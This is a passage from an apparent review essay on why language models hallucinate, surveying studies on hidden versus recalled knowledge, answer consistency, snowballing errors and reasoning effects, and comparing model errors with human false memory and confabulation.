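| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.002 |

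Two right and four wrong candidates make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities rank only three of these pairs correctly, because "Volvo" is more probable than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" is more probable than none of them. K is 3/8 when measured by these probabilities and 8/8 when measured by the classifier.

This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random ranking would put both right answers on top once in 15 tries, and both contain a word from the question. The classifier also scored every answer below one half, so it ranked the answers correctly but classified none of them as correct. The overall results are stronger evidence. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The classifier outperformed every output-based measure for each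 model on each type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. But recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A person who could not name a bus manufacturer might still pick it from a list, and the classifier similarly uses the hidden state after the model has been given a candidate answer. Hidden knowledge in this sense means that the weights contain enough information to favour the right answer, not that the model computed the answer and then suppressed it.

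This result is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' finding that hidden states mainly reflect recall. Their detectors compared answers to different questions, so they could often tell correct answers from wrong ones by picking up signs that the model had learned a lot about the subject. Gekhman and colleagues compared candidate answers to the same question, which all share a subject, so the subject's popularity can't separate correct answers from wrong ones. The Volvo case also suggests that hidden states can favour the correct answer over a strongly associated wrong one, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

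Such errors only partly fit either side of the main dispute. An association with BMW engines probably led Gemma to the wrong answer, as Marcus would expect. But the model also contained information that distinguished the bus from the engine, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the error.

### Stored facts that larger models can't recall

Gekhman and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters. Outside researchers can't examine the hidden states of the largest commercial models, but they can test what those models produce under different conditions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

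To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage, typically about 100 words long, up to the point where the answer appeared. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If it was right in more than half of eight attempts at either task, the fact counted as encoded. To count as known, a fact had to pass a harder test, in which the model answered four questions correctly more than half the time without seeing the passage. Two questions ran in the original direction and two in reverse. For example, one might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

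GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. In the strongest models, encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Many of these models' errors about obscure facts were therefore failures to recall information they had stored.

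Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs only one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. A model could also complete a Wikipedia passage by reproducing memorised text. A defender of the recombination account could say that the models had stored the article's wording rather than the fact, so they failed when the question used other words.

The models showed the reversal curse when they had to produce an answer themselves, but not when they could choose from several options. This also makes it less likely that they had stored only the order of the words, because such a model should have had trouble with the reverse questions even when given options. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour as training text, so the models may have stored a much smaller share of facts that appear only in obscure sources. But when one of these large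 models gets a fact from Wikipedia wrong, the error is weak evidence that the fact is missing from its weights.

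## How models behave when their false statements are questioned

DeepSeek-V3 appeared to be guessing when it gave three different birthdays for the same person, because a stored falsehood should produce the same answer each time. Such guesses come from a prior, which is whatever a model treats as likely before it uses specific information about the case. Researchers can test other false statements by repeating the question, without access to the model's weights. The program must pick tokens with some randomness, because otherwise even a pure guess would normally be the same every time.

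### Measuring whether answers agree

It is harder than it sounds to tell whether two answers differ, because a model can word one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning. They have a model answer each question ten times. Another language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

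SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

This is the simpler of two versions. The other also uses the probability the model gave to each answer, and the two perform about equally well.

If a model gives the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", the three answers form one group, so P is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0. A measure that treated each wording as a different answer would give ln 3, or 1.10. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays form three groups, so their semantic entropy is 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. Ten answers that split seven to three between two meanings would give −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61.

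Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. On the scale used earlier for detectors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. Many of the wrong answers therefore varied in meaning from one attempt to the next, which is evidence against the models having stored them as falsehoods.

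The researchers call these unstable errors confabulations, using the word more narrowly than Hinton does. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a closely related one. Their method is not meant to catch false answers that a model repeats every time it is asked.

### The authors of books that do not exist

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to invented references. They asked six models for five existing works on each of 200 topics in computer science, then searched the web for the exact titles. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles, and the worst model, a version of Llama 2, invented 76.7%.

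The researchers then asked each model, in three separate conversations, who had written each work. They took the idea from detectives, who question witnesses separately and compare their stories. For GPT-4, the overlap between the lists of authors separated real titles from invented ones with a score of 0.88. Asking whether the work existed did about as well, at 0.89, but asking about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2.

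One of the test titles was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". Separate conversations produced different authors, including Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, who did write a book called *Communication Complexity and Applications*. In other cases, the false authors stayed the same. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", and all three times it was asked who wrote it, it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

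Under the lookup account, a model would answer "Hillier and Lieberman" if the question matched the wrong entry. But their names also often appear near the words "operations research" in text, and a person who knew the field might guess them too. Asking for the year and publisher as well would help test the lookup account, because those details should also come from their real book if the model had matched the wrong entry.

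Stable falsehoods therefore include some guesses, such as the invented package names, as well as common misconceptions. Guesses are especially likely to be stable when the invented thing closely resembles a famous one.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models often have enough information to detect their own inventions, so better ways of generating text could prevent some of them. That seems right, but the information could be very simple. Kalai and Vempala's program, which consists of a list of facts and a random guesser, would also name the same authors each time it was asked about a real work and different ones each time it was asked about an invented work. So although inconsistent answers are a good sign that a model lacks a fact, we can learn little from them about how it holds the facts it has.

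### Asking a model whether it knows

A more direct approach is to ask models how sure they are. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when these were suitably formatted. On open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates were encouraging, and they improved when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one of them. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The models could partly do this on new kinds of task, but their predictions there were poorly calibrated.

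Good calibration doesn't require much insight into the facts. The familiarity signals that researchers have found inside models could be enough for quite sensible estimates of how likely an answer is to be right.

Whether a model reports knowing an answer also depends on how the question is worded. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked about a brown, fibrous kind of coal. When the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", the model answered that it did not. In another example, a model replied that it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed false answer to the "Do you know" version.

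Models can also miss falsehoods they wrote themselves. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models change one detail in a true sentence, such as a musician's nationality from Scottish to Irish, and later asked them whether the sentence contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected only 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately, but 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. It detected more than 80% of false sentences about geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment.

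These falsehoods were written on request, so they may not resemble the model's natural errors. Kadotani and colleagues checked this by hiding the false word and asking the model to fill the gap. It produced the same word in 3.17% of cases, compared with 0.775% expected by chance. They take this as support for their method, but it also means the model would hardly ever have made these particular errors unprompted. The large gain from reasoning still shows that the model often had the relevant fact but did not use it in a quick answer.

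### False claims that a model rejects when asked separately

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked at falsehoods that models produced in the course of defending a wrong answer. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, where the answer was always yes;
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, where the answer was always no;
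- whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a list of 12 flights, where the answer was always no.

ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. Both began with "Yes" or "No" in more than 95% of cases, before any visible working. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer cannot in general solve such problems in the single step that produces one token, so it often starts with the wrong word. That word becomes part of the text, and the model continues with an explanation that fits it. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685.

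The researchers then asked the models about these claims in new conversations. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. For example, when asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. It had also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in a separate conversation it said he went to Bowdoin. HALoGEN used the same kind of senator question and left open whether models had learned where the senators studied, but GPT-4 had evidently learned this about Hale.

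The 87% figure may overstate how well the models recognize false claims, because the researchers tested them only on false claims. A model that answered "no" every time would have rejected 100%. Including true claims would have shown how much of the 87% was real recognition. However, a tendency to answer "no" does not explain how a model could name Bowdoin.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to association rather than a tendency to stay consistent. On this view, false text makes a false answer more likely, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. If a prompt mentioned a wrong answer only to reject it, association should still make the model more likely to give that answer, whereas a tendency to stay consistent should make it less likely to.

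Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. Nearly all of the remaining wrong answers, however, included at least one claim that the models would reject when asked about it separately. Many of the errors in this study thus came from the order in which the models produced their text, so a list of the errors would not reliably show what the models had failed to learn.

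### Two scientists and one decisive fact

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* looks for the same gap between having a fact and using it, but in newer models than ChatGPT and GPT-4. It tests GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all without web search.

The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists and picked out the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, the correct answer. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether Einstein had won that prize and whether Witten had. They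 made 2,925 such questions, each with two checks.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both checks were right | Share of wrong choices made with both checks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
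| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |

The last column suggests that about half of the errors did not happen because the model lacked the decisive fact. But the checks were yes-or-no questions, so a model could pass them by luck. Suppose that whenever a model got only one check right, it had learned that fact and answered the other check at random. Random answers are right as often as they are wrong, so it would pass both checks by luck as often as it failed one. On that assumption, luck could account for 133 of the 159 errors that GPT-5.2 made with both checks right at high reasoning, but only 18 of Gemini's 74. Gemini's errors are therefore the clearest cases of a model failing to use what it had learned, though Gemini also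 helped write the questions.

The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, and every model did better on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning was wrong in 8.2% of them, compared with 13.5% of the others. A simple preference for famous names therefore does not explain these errors. One likely reason for the difference is that models have learned more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out.

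The researchers blame more specific associations, such as the one between a scientist and a prize. They support this with a theorem, which in simplified form is

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ π(shortcut) / π(right).

Here π measures how common each pattern is in the training text, and ≳ means "is roughly at least". The theorem assumes that the rest of the question does not change how plausible the model finds one candidate compared with the other. It therefore assumes that the model ignores the decisive fact and does not explain why. The researchers also had no access to the commercial models' training text, so they could not measure π.

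Questioning the models further would not have exposed many of these errors. DeepSeek without reasoning reported an average confidence of 84.9 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers, though Gemini and Claude reported clearly lower confidence in their wrong answers. On the same questions, semantic entropy scored only 0.53 at detecting the errors of a small Llama model. Errors that follow a strong association seem to be stable, so a method that looks for disagreement between a model's answers misses them.

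A second test requires no specialist knowledge. It grew out of questions such as whether someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away should walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4%.

Like GPT-3's answer about the dead cow, the advice to walk is good evidence that the model followed an association, here between short distances and walking, and did not use whatever it represents about car washes. The advice is not exactly a hallucination, since it states no false fact.

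### Exact tasks with probable wrong answers

Some tasks have exact answers that do not depend on facts about the world, which makes it easier to see the influence of a model's prior toward probable text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained to continue text would do better when the right answer was probable text, even where probability should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

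In one test, GPT-4 was asked to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

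GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare versions of them. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

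The first four words of the apocalypse sentence have the same lengths as those in the real message, so GPT-4 apparently used some of the information in the cipher and filled in the rest with a likely sentence. A person reading bad handwriting does much the same, so relying on a prior does not by itself show a lack of understanding. The difference in GPT-4's performance on shifts of 12 and 13 is stronger evidence of such a lack, because anyone who understood the procedure could apply either.

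Reasoning reduces this effect but did not at first remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to write more before answering when the answer was improbable. Larger shifts take more steps but are not always rarer, so *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used them to separate a task's difficulty from its familiarity. It found effects of both probability and memorisation, but also signs of real reasoning. Newer models may do far better on all these tasks.

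### Agreement about invented things

Different models often share a prior. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models to write four-option multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts as if they were real, and to mark one option as correct. One question was which celestial event will announce the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith, with the options five stars converging, solar serpents dancing, an eclipse of twin moons and a blue comet. Other models then answered the questions without further information.

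The models that gave an answer matched the marked answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In another version, the first model wrote a paragraph about its invented concept before writing the question. The other models matched the marked answer 86% of the time, even though they never saw the paragraph.

Zhou and colleagues looked for simple explanations. In the questions written with a paragraph, the marked answer was often the longest, but not often enough to explain the 86% result. The option that a model found most probable as free text was the marked answer for only about a third of the questions written without a paragraph and about half of those written with one. Three of the researchers also tried 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models.

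*Shared Imagination* began by asking a model to invent something, which may differ from hallucination. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) scored 79 models on imagination and hallucination in the same pieces of writing, and found that most kinds of imagination were associated with less hallucination. But in *Shared Imagination*, only the model writing the question was asked to invent. The models answering it treated the Zorban faith as real, which is much closer to an ordinary hallucination. Some could tell that a concept was fictional when asked directly, but answered questions about it anyway.

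The models might agree because they learned from similar text, or because they learned about the same world. The Zorban faith doesn't exist, so they couldn't have reached the same answer from facts about it, but they could have reached it from a shared sense of how people write such questions. Knowledge of real things may help with other questions. One asks what does not help a story resonate with readers, and a model that had learned what stories are like could reasonably choose "adherence to established literary conventions" over "universal human experiences". But if such knowledge explained most of the agreement, educated people should have done nearly as well as the models. The researchers did poorly, which suggests that the agreement comes mostly from shared text, although three people guessing across 17 subjects is a small comparison.

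Older models such as GPT-NeoX did little better than chance, while base versions of newer models did as well as the chat versions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the cause is the pretraining text. Newer models may have learned from web pages written by ChatGPT, which would make them more alike. The older models may also just have been bad at multiple-choice questions.

Models can also share errors about real subjects. In the test with pairs of scientists, all four models got the same ten questions wrong at both settings. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been expected to miss fewer than one question in the whole set, even at the reasoning setting alone. Shared associations could explain this, but the ten questions could also have been unusually hard or flawed.

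For most guesses, a prior learned from text and a prior that reflects the world are hard to tell apart, because text partly reflects the world. Large cities appear in more documents, and more people are born in them. The two priors differ only where text gives a distorted picture of the world, as with the shift ciphers. A shift of 12 is as valid as a shift of 13 but much rarer in text, and GPT-4's performance followed their frequency in text. A similar test for hallucinations would ask for the birthplaces of many invented people, then compare the answers with how many people are born in each city and how often documents mention it.

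### What falling error rates can show

Hallucination rates have fallen on many tests. In Agrawal and colleagues' 2023 comparison, GPT-3 invented 74% of its references, ChatGPT 60% and GPT-4 47%. The prompt required exactly five titles, which left little room to decline, so the newer models had probably learned more titles. But a model could also lower its rate by listing only famous textbooks.

Other reductions come mainly from declining to answer. OpenAI's 2025 summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

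| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini but gave slightly fewer right answers, so greater knowledge can't explain the drop in errors. It didn't decline questions at random either, because if o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have got only about 12% right. The newer model must have had a fairly good signal of which answers would be wrong. This progress in self-knowledge matters to users, but it doesn't show that the model represents more of the world.

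Access to documents can reduce errors even more. When the prompts for the questions about pairs of scientists included both scientists' profiles, models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the worst error rate fell from 37.2% to 3.4%. The models still had to compare the profiles with the description, but they no longer had to recall anything, so the improvement doesn't reflect a change in what their weights contain. Search can help in a similar way if it finds the right page.

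Extra reasoning has a less consistent effect. It cut Claude's error rate on those questions from 23.9% to 6.2%, barely helped GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse. Where it helps, as it did with GPT-5.5's answers about chess, the errors it removes did not come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

Models may also have been trained on the test questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from a popular exam-style benchmark to refer to their subjects indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This is weak evidence of memorisation, since the rewording may have made the questions harder. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall. But the risk is real for any public test of factual errors.

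A single hallucination rate combines several largely unrelated things. Comparing models properly requires the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, both with and without search. Even then, a model could make fewer errors about birthdays or book titles because it has memorized more facts, without having a better world model.

The everyday questions about car washes are more useful for this purpose. The prompt contains everything specific to the case, so there is nothing to search for, and the model has to pick one of two actions. If successive models made fewer errors on new questions of this kind, that would probably mean they represent such situations better, or at least use their representations more often. The questions have to be new because once a puzzle like the car wash becomes well known, a model can learn the answer from online discussions.

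## How the errors compare with those of human memory

Geoffrey Hinton argues that humans hallucinate too, so hallucination doesn't set models apart from them. If he is right, an error that wouldn't make us doubt a person's understanding shouldn't make us doubt a model's. But human memory fails in more than one way, and healthy people get details of real events wrong much more often than they describe events that never happened.

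### Stories, testimony and word lists

The classic evidence that people rebuild their memories instead of replaying them comes from *Remembering*, a 1932 book by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. He asked English participants to read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", twice, then write it down from memory about 15 minutes later and again after weeks, months or years. In the story, two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and one joins a war party of ghosts. The retellings became shorter and more English. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and some participants left out the ghosts. Bartlett concluded that people keep a general impression and a few details, and fill in the rest from schemas, their organised knowledge of how things usually go.

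Bartlett reported few numbers and did not press his readers for accuracy. In 1967 Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson found that people changed the story much less when told to be strictly accurate, so some of Bartlett's readers may have been trying to tell a good story rather than to remember the original. But Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger repeated the experiment in 1999 and again found many distortions. Over six months, these distortions made up a growing share of what people wrote.

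Hinton's example is John Dean, President Nixon's former White House lawyer. In June 1973 Dean described dozens of conversations to the Senate committee investigating Watergate, in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. Nixon had secretly recorded some of these conversations, and in 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared two of them with Dean's testimony.

Dean testified that Nixon opened a meeting in September 1972 by telling him he had done a good job and that he was pleased the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the men charged. Nixon said neither thing then, though he did praise Dean later in the meeting. Dean also dated a conversation about paying the burglars a million dollars eight days too early. He said he had met a man in the coffee shop of the Mayflower Hotel, but the man was staying at a different hotel, whose coffee shop was called the Mayflower.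 Dean was still right about the most important point, that Nixon knew of the cover-up and approved of it.

Dean is a good example of sincere error in someone who plainly understood what was going on. His testimony doesn't illustrate fabrication well, because he did attend the meetings with Nixon. It is more like a model's mistake about Harry Shearer's nationality than an invented pet chicken.

Word lists make false memories easier to count. In 1959 the psychologist James Deese read people lists of 12 words, all related to a word that was left out. One list included "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". When people recalled that list straight afterwards, 44% included "sleep", but for some other lists nobody included the missing word. The rate depended closely on how often the listed words made people think of the missing one in association tests. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen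 McDermott found false recall rates of 40% in one experiment and 55% in another, which used more and longer lists. In later recognition tests, people identified the missing words as part of the lists about as often as words they had heard, and many said they remembered hearing them.

Deese found that word association predicts which false memories people will have, but people who falsely remember the word "sleep" also know what sleep is. So errors that follow associations, as some of GPT-J's did, don't establish the recombination account, because a system that makes them may have more than associations.

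### Why a useful memory might distort

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, built a computer model of how learning could produce such distortions. One network represents the hippocampus, a part of the brain people need to form new memories of events. It memorises an event after a single exposure. When given random noise, it returns the events it has stored, much as the hippocampus seems to replay experiences during rest.

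These replayed events train a second network, which represents the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. It compresses each event into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the event from them, which it can do well only by learning what events have in common. In one test, the events were 10,000 pictures of simple coloured shapes, and the trained network could rebuild a whole picture from part of it.

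In a fuller version, the first network stores in detail only what the second one predicts badly. Suppose someone sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest. The system stores the animal in detail, but keeps little more than the concept of a forest for the rest of the scene. When it recalls the scene, it fills in what forests usually contain. The learned structure that lets it make inferences about new scenes therefore also makes its memories more like typical scenes. A post about the work, also called *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, reports that the simulations also produced false memories in the word-list test.

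*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026) describes a newer version that replaces the second network with the language models Mistral 7B and GPT-2. The system stores each episode as a compressed gist plus its most surprising parts, and the language model expands this into a full account. Spens and Burgess report that the accounts drift towards what the model predicts, and that this drift resembles that in human memories.

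This work supports Hinton by describing a mechanism in which learned structure causes errors. But it shows only that learned structure can cause such errors, not that it is the only cause or that it causes chatbots' hallucinations. The compression account also predicts that a system will fill a forest with typical trees, whether or not the system represents how trees relate to anything else. And because the newer version assumes that a language model can stand in for the neocortex, it is weak evidence that the two work alike.

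### Patients who confabulate

In medicine, "confabulation" usually means something more drastic than Dean's mistakes. It often occurs in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually caused by a vitamin deficiency from heavy drinking. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital might describe going to work yesterday, and believe it. Such stories are often made from real memories of another time or place, and patients tend not to be troubled when someone points out that the story is false. One common explanation is that the damaged brain fails to check whether a memory that comes to mind belongs to the time and place in question.

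Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued early on for calling the errors of language models "confabulation". De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, develop the comparison from psychiatry, where a hallucination is a false perception. A language model perceives nothing, so they prefer "confabulation" for plausible falsehoods that fill a gap. They don't apply the word to errors that a model learned from false training text, because the model is then "simply misinformed".

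They also write that the likeness lies "primarily at the level of observable behaviour", because people and models produce falsehoods in different ways. A patient has lost part of a system for remembering personal experiences and checking those memories. A language model never had such experiences, and its gaps come from information that was missing from the training text or was not encoded in the weights.

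De Boer and colleagues conclude that the errors of current models often resemble pathological mistakes more than everyday ones. But some of their own examples are mistakes that healthy people make. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both people and models may answer "two", overlooking that it was Noah. Eyewitnesses asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other may later remember broken glass that was not there.

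A wrong detail about a real person resembles ordinary memory distortion, while a fabrication, such as a nonexistent book with a named author and publisher, looks more like clinical confabulation. But patients with Korsakoff's syndrome confabulate mainly about their own lives and much less about general facts, whereas models invent facts of every sort. Patients also tend to hold on to their stories, but GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when asked about them in a new conversation.

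### Giving models the human tests

Several groups have given the word-list test to language models. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, showed 12 lists to six open models and then tested them on 168 words, one at a time. They cite a study in which people wrongly accepted 70% of the related words that were not on the lists. Gemma 2 9B accepted 20%, Llama 3.1 8B 7%, and the three larger models between 0% and 1%. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of the related words, but it also accepted about a third of the unrelated ones, so it showed no particular tendency to accept related words.

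*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the related words that were not on the lists and 5.3% of the other words that were not on them. Two smaller models accepted none of the related words. The paper describes GPT-4.1's errors as consistent with human ones, but the gap of about six percentage points is far smaller than the human effect.

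These tests are unfair to people, however, because the lists stayed in the models' prompts. The models could attend to every word, like a person answering with the list in hand. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models scored close to the maximum on ten memory tasks. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. When the models had to summarise what they had seen in at most four short notes and answer from the notes alone, their scores became more like those of the 50 people in the study, although the models did not always forget the same kinds of things.

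In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-like false memories appear when a system has only a compressed record. They used models that keep two records of a prompt. The first, which attention uses, has a separate entry for each earlier token. The second is a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. They showed each model a word list, deleted one of the records, and asked whether a certain word had been on the list. The table gives the percentage of absent words that each model accepted as having been on the list.

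| Model | Related word, both records | Related word, attention only | Related word, summary only | Unrelated word, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 0% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 29% | 29% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% | 5% | 45% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0% | 60% | 99% | 18% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0% | 32% | 72% | 0% |

When they had only the summary, all six models accepted many more related words than unrelated ones, as people do. With attention alone, three of the models had clearly fewer false memories. The other three still had many, possibly because such a state never occurred in training. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a record may itself cause some of the errors.

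They also tested lists that contained words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", and asked about "sunlight". When Qwen3.5-4B had only its summary of the list, it accepted 32% of such compounds, compared with 18% or 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts. This is a clear case of recombination, but people make the same mistake even though they have much more than fragments to work with. Psychologists call it a memory conjunction error.

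Cao and colleagues found something similar when GPT-4.1 read a long list that paired made-up names of objects and places, then judged whether particular pairs had been on it. The model accepted at least 97% of the real pairs whether each object appeared with one place or 20. But the share of false pairs it accepted, which recombined names from the list, rose from 17% to 53%. In an older study of people, the share of false pairs that participants accepted rose from 9% to 22% as the number of pairings went from one to four.

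Errors about facts in a model's weights are closer to hallucination than any of these, since the model cannot reread its training text. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B more than 14,000 factual questions and grouped them by how many similar facts surrounded each one. Accuracy fell from 100% when there were fewer than 50 similar facts to 11% when there were more than 1,000. This fits the idea that similar memories interfere with each other, as they do in people. But the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how well known their subjects were. A perfect score from such a small model also suggests that the first group contained few questions.

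### False memories in a similarity search

Barman and colleagues also gave the word lists to a system far simpler than a language model. It turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, so that words with related meanings get similar vectors. It then judges whether a word was on the list only by how similar its vector is to the stored ones. At a setting where it accepted no unrelated words, it accepted 58.3% of the related words that were missing from the lists. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports the same figure and puts the human rate at about 55%. It is more interesting that the effect occurs at all in such a simple system than that the two rates are close. The closeness means little because the human rate is for recalling the missing word unprompted, while the system was shown the word and accepted it.

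Barman and colleagues prove that some systems of this type cannot avoid such errors. Suppose a system scores words by a weighted sum of the numbers in their vectors and accepts any word that scores above a threshold. Suppose also that the vector for "sleep" is exactly a weighted average of the vectors for the words on the list. Then its score is the same average of their scores:

score(sleep) = a₁ × score(bed) + a₂ × score(rest) + a₃ × score(tired) + …,

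where the weights a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are never negative and add up to 1. If "bed", "rest" and "tired" score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.90 and count equally, "sleep" scores 0.90. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so any threshold that accepts every word on the list also accepts "sleep". If "sleep" is only close to such an average, the system still accepts it as long as the listed words clear the threshold comfortably.

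A system can avoid these errors by checking the list itself. When the list was in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B never accepted a missing word as one of the listed words. According to Barman and colleagues, though, its hidden states still placed the missing words as close to the listed ones as the theorem predicts.

### Knowing where a memory came from

Marcus objected to Hinton that healthy people seldom invent things outright. But they can do so if someone suggests the event to them. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults four stories from their childhoods and said that relatives had supplied them all. One story, about getting lost in a shopping centre, was invented. About a quarter of the participants came to remember it at least in part. The question about the "famous meeting" between Nietzsche and Watt also suggests an event that never happened, and OLMo usually answered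 as if it had.

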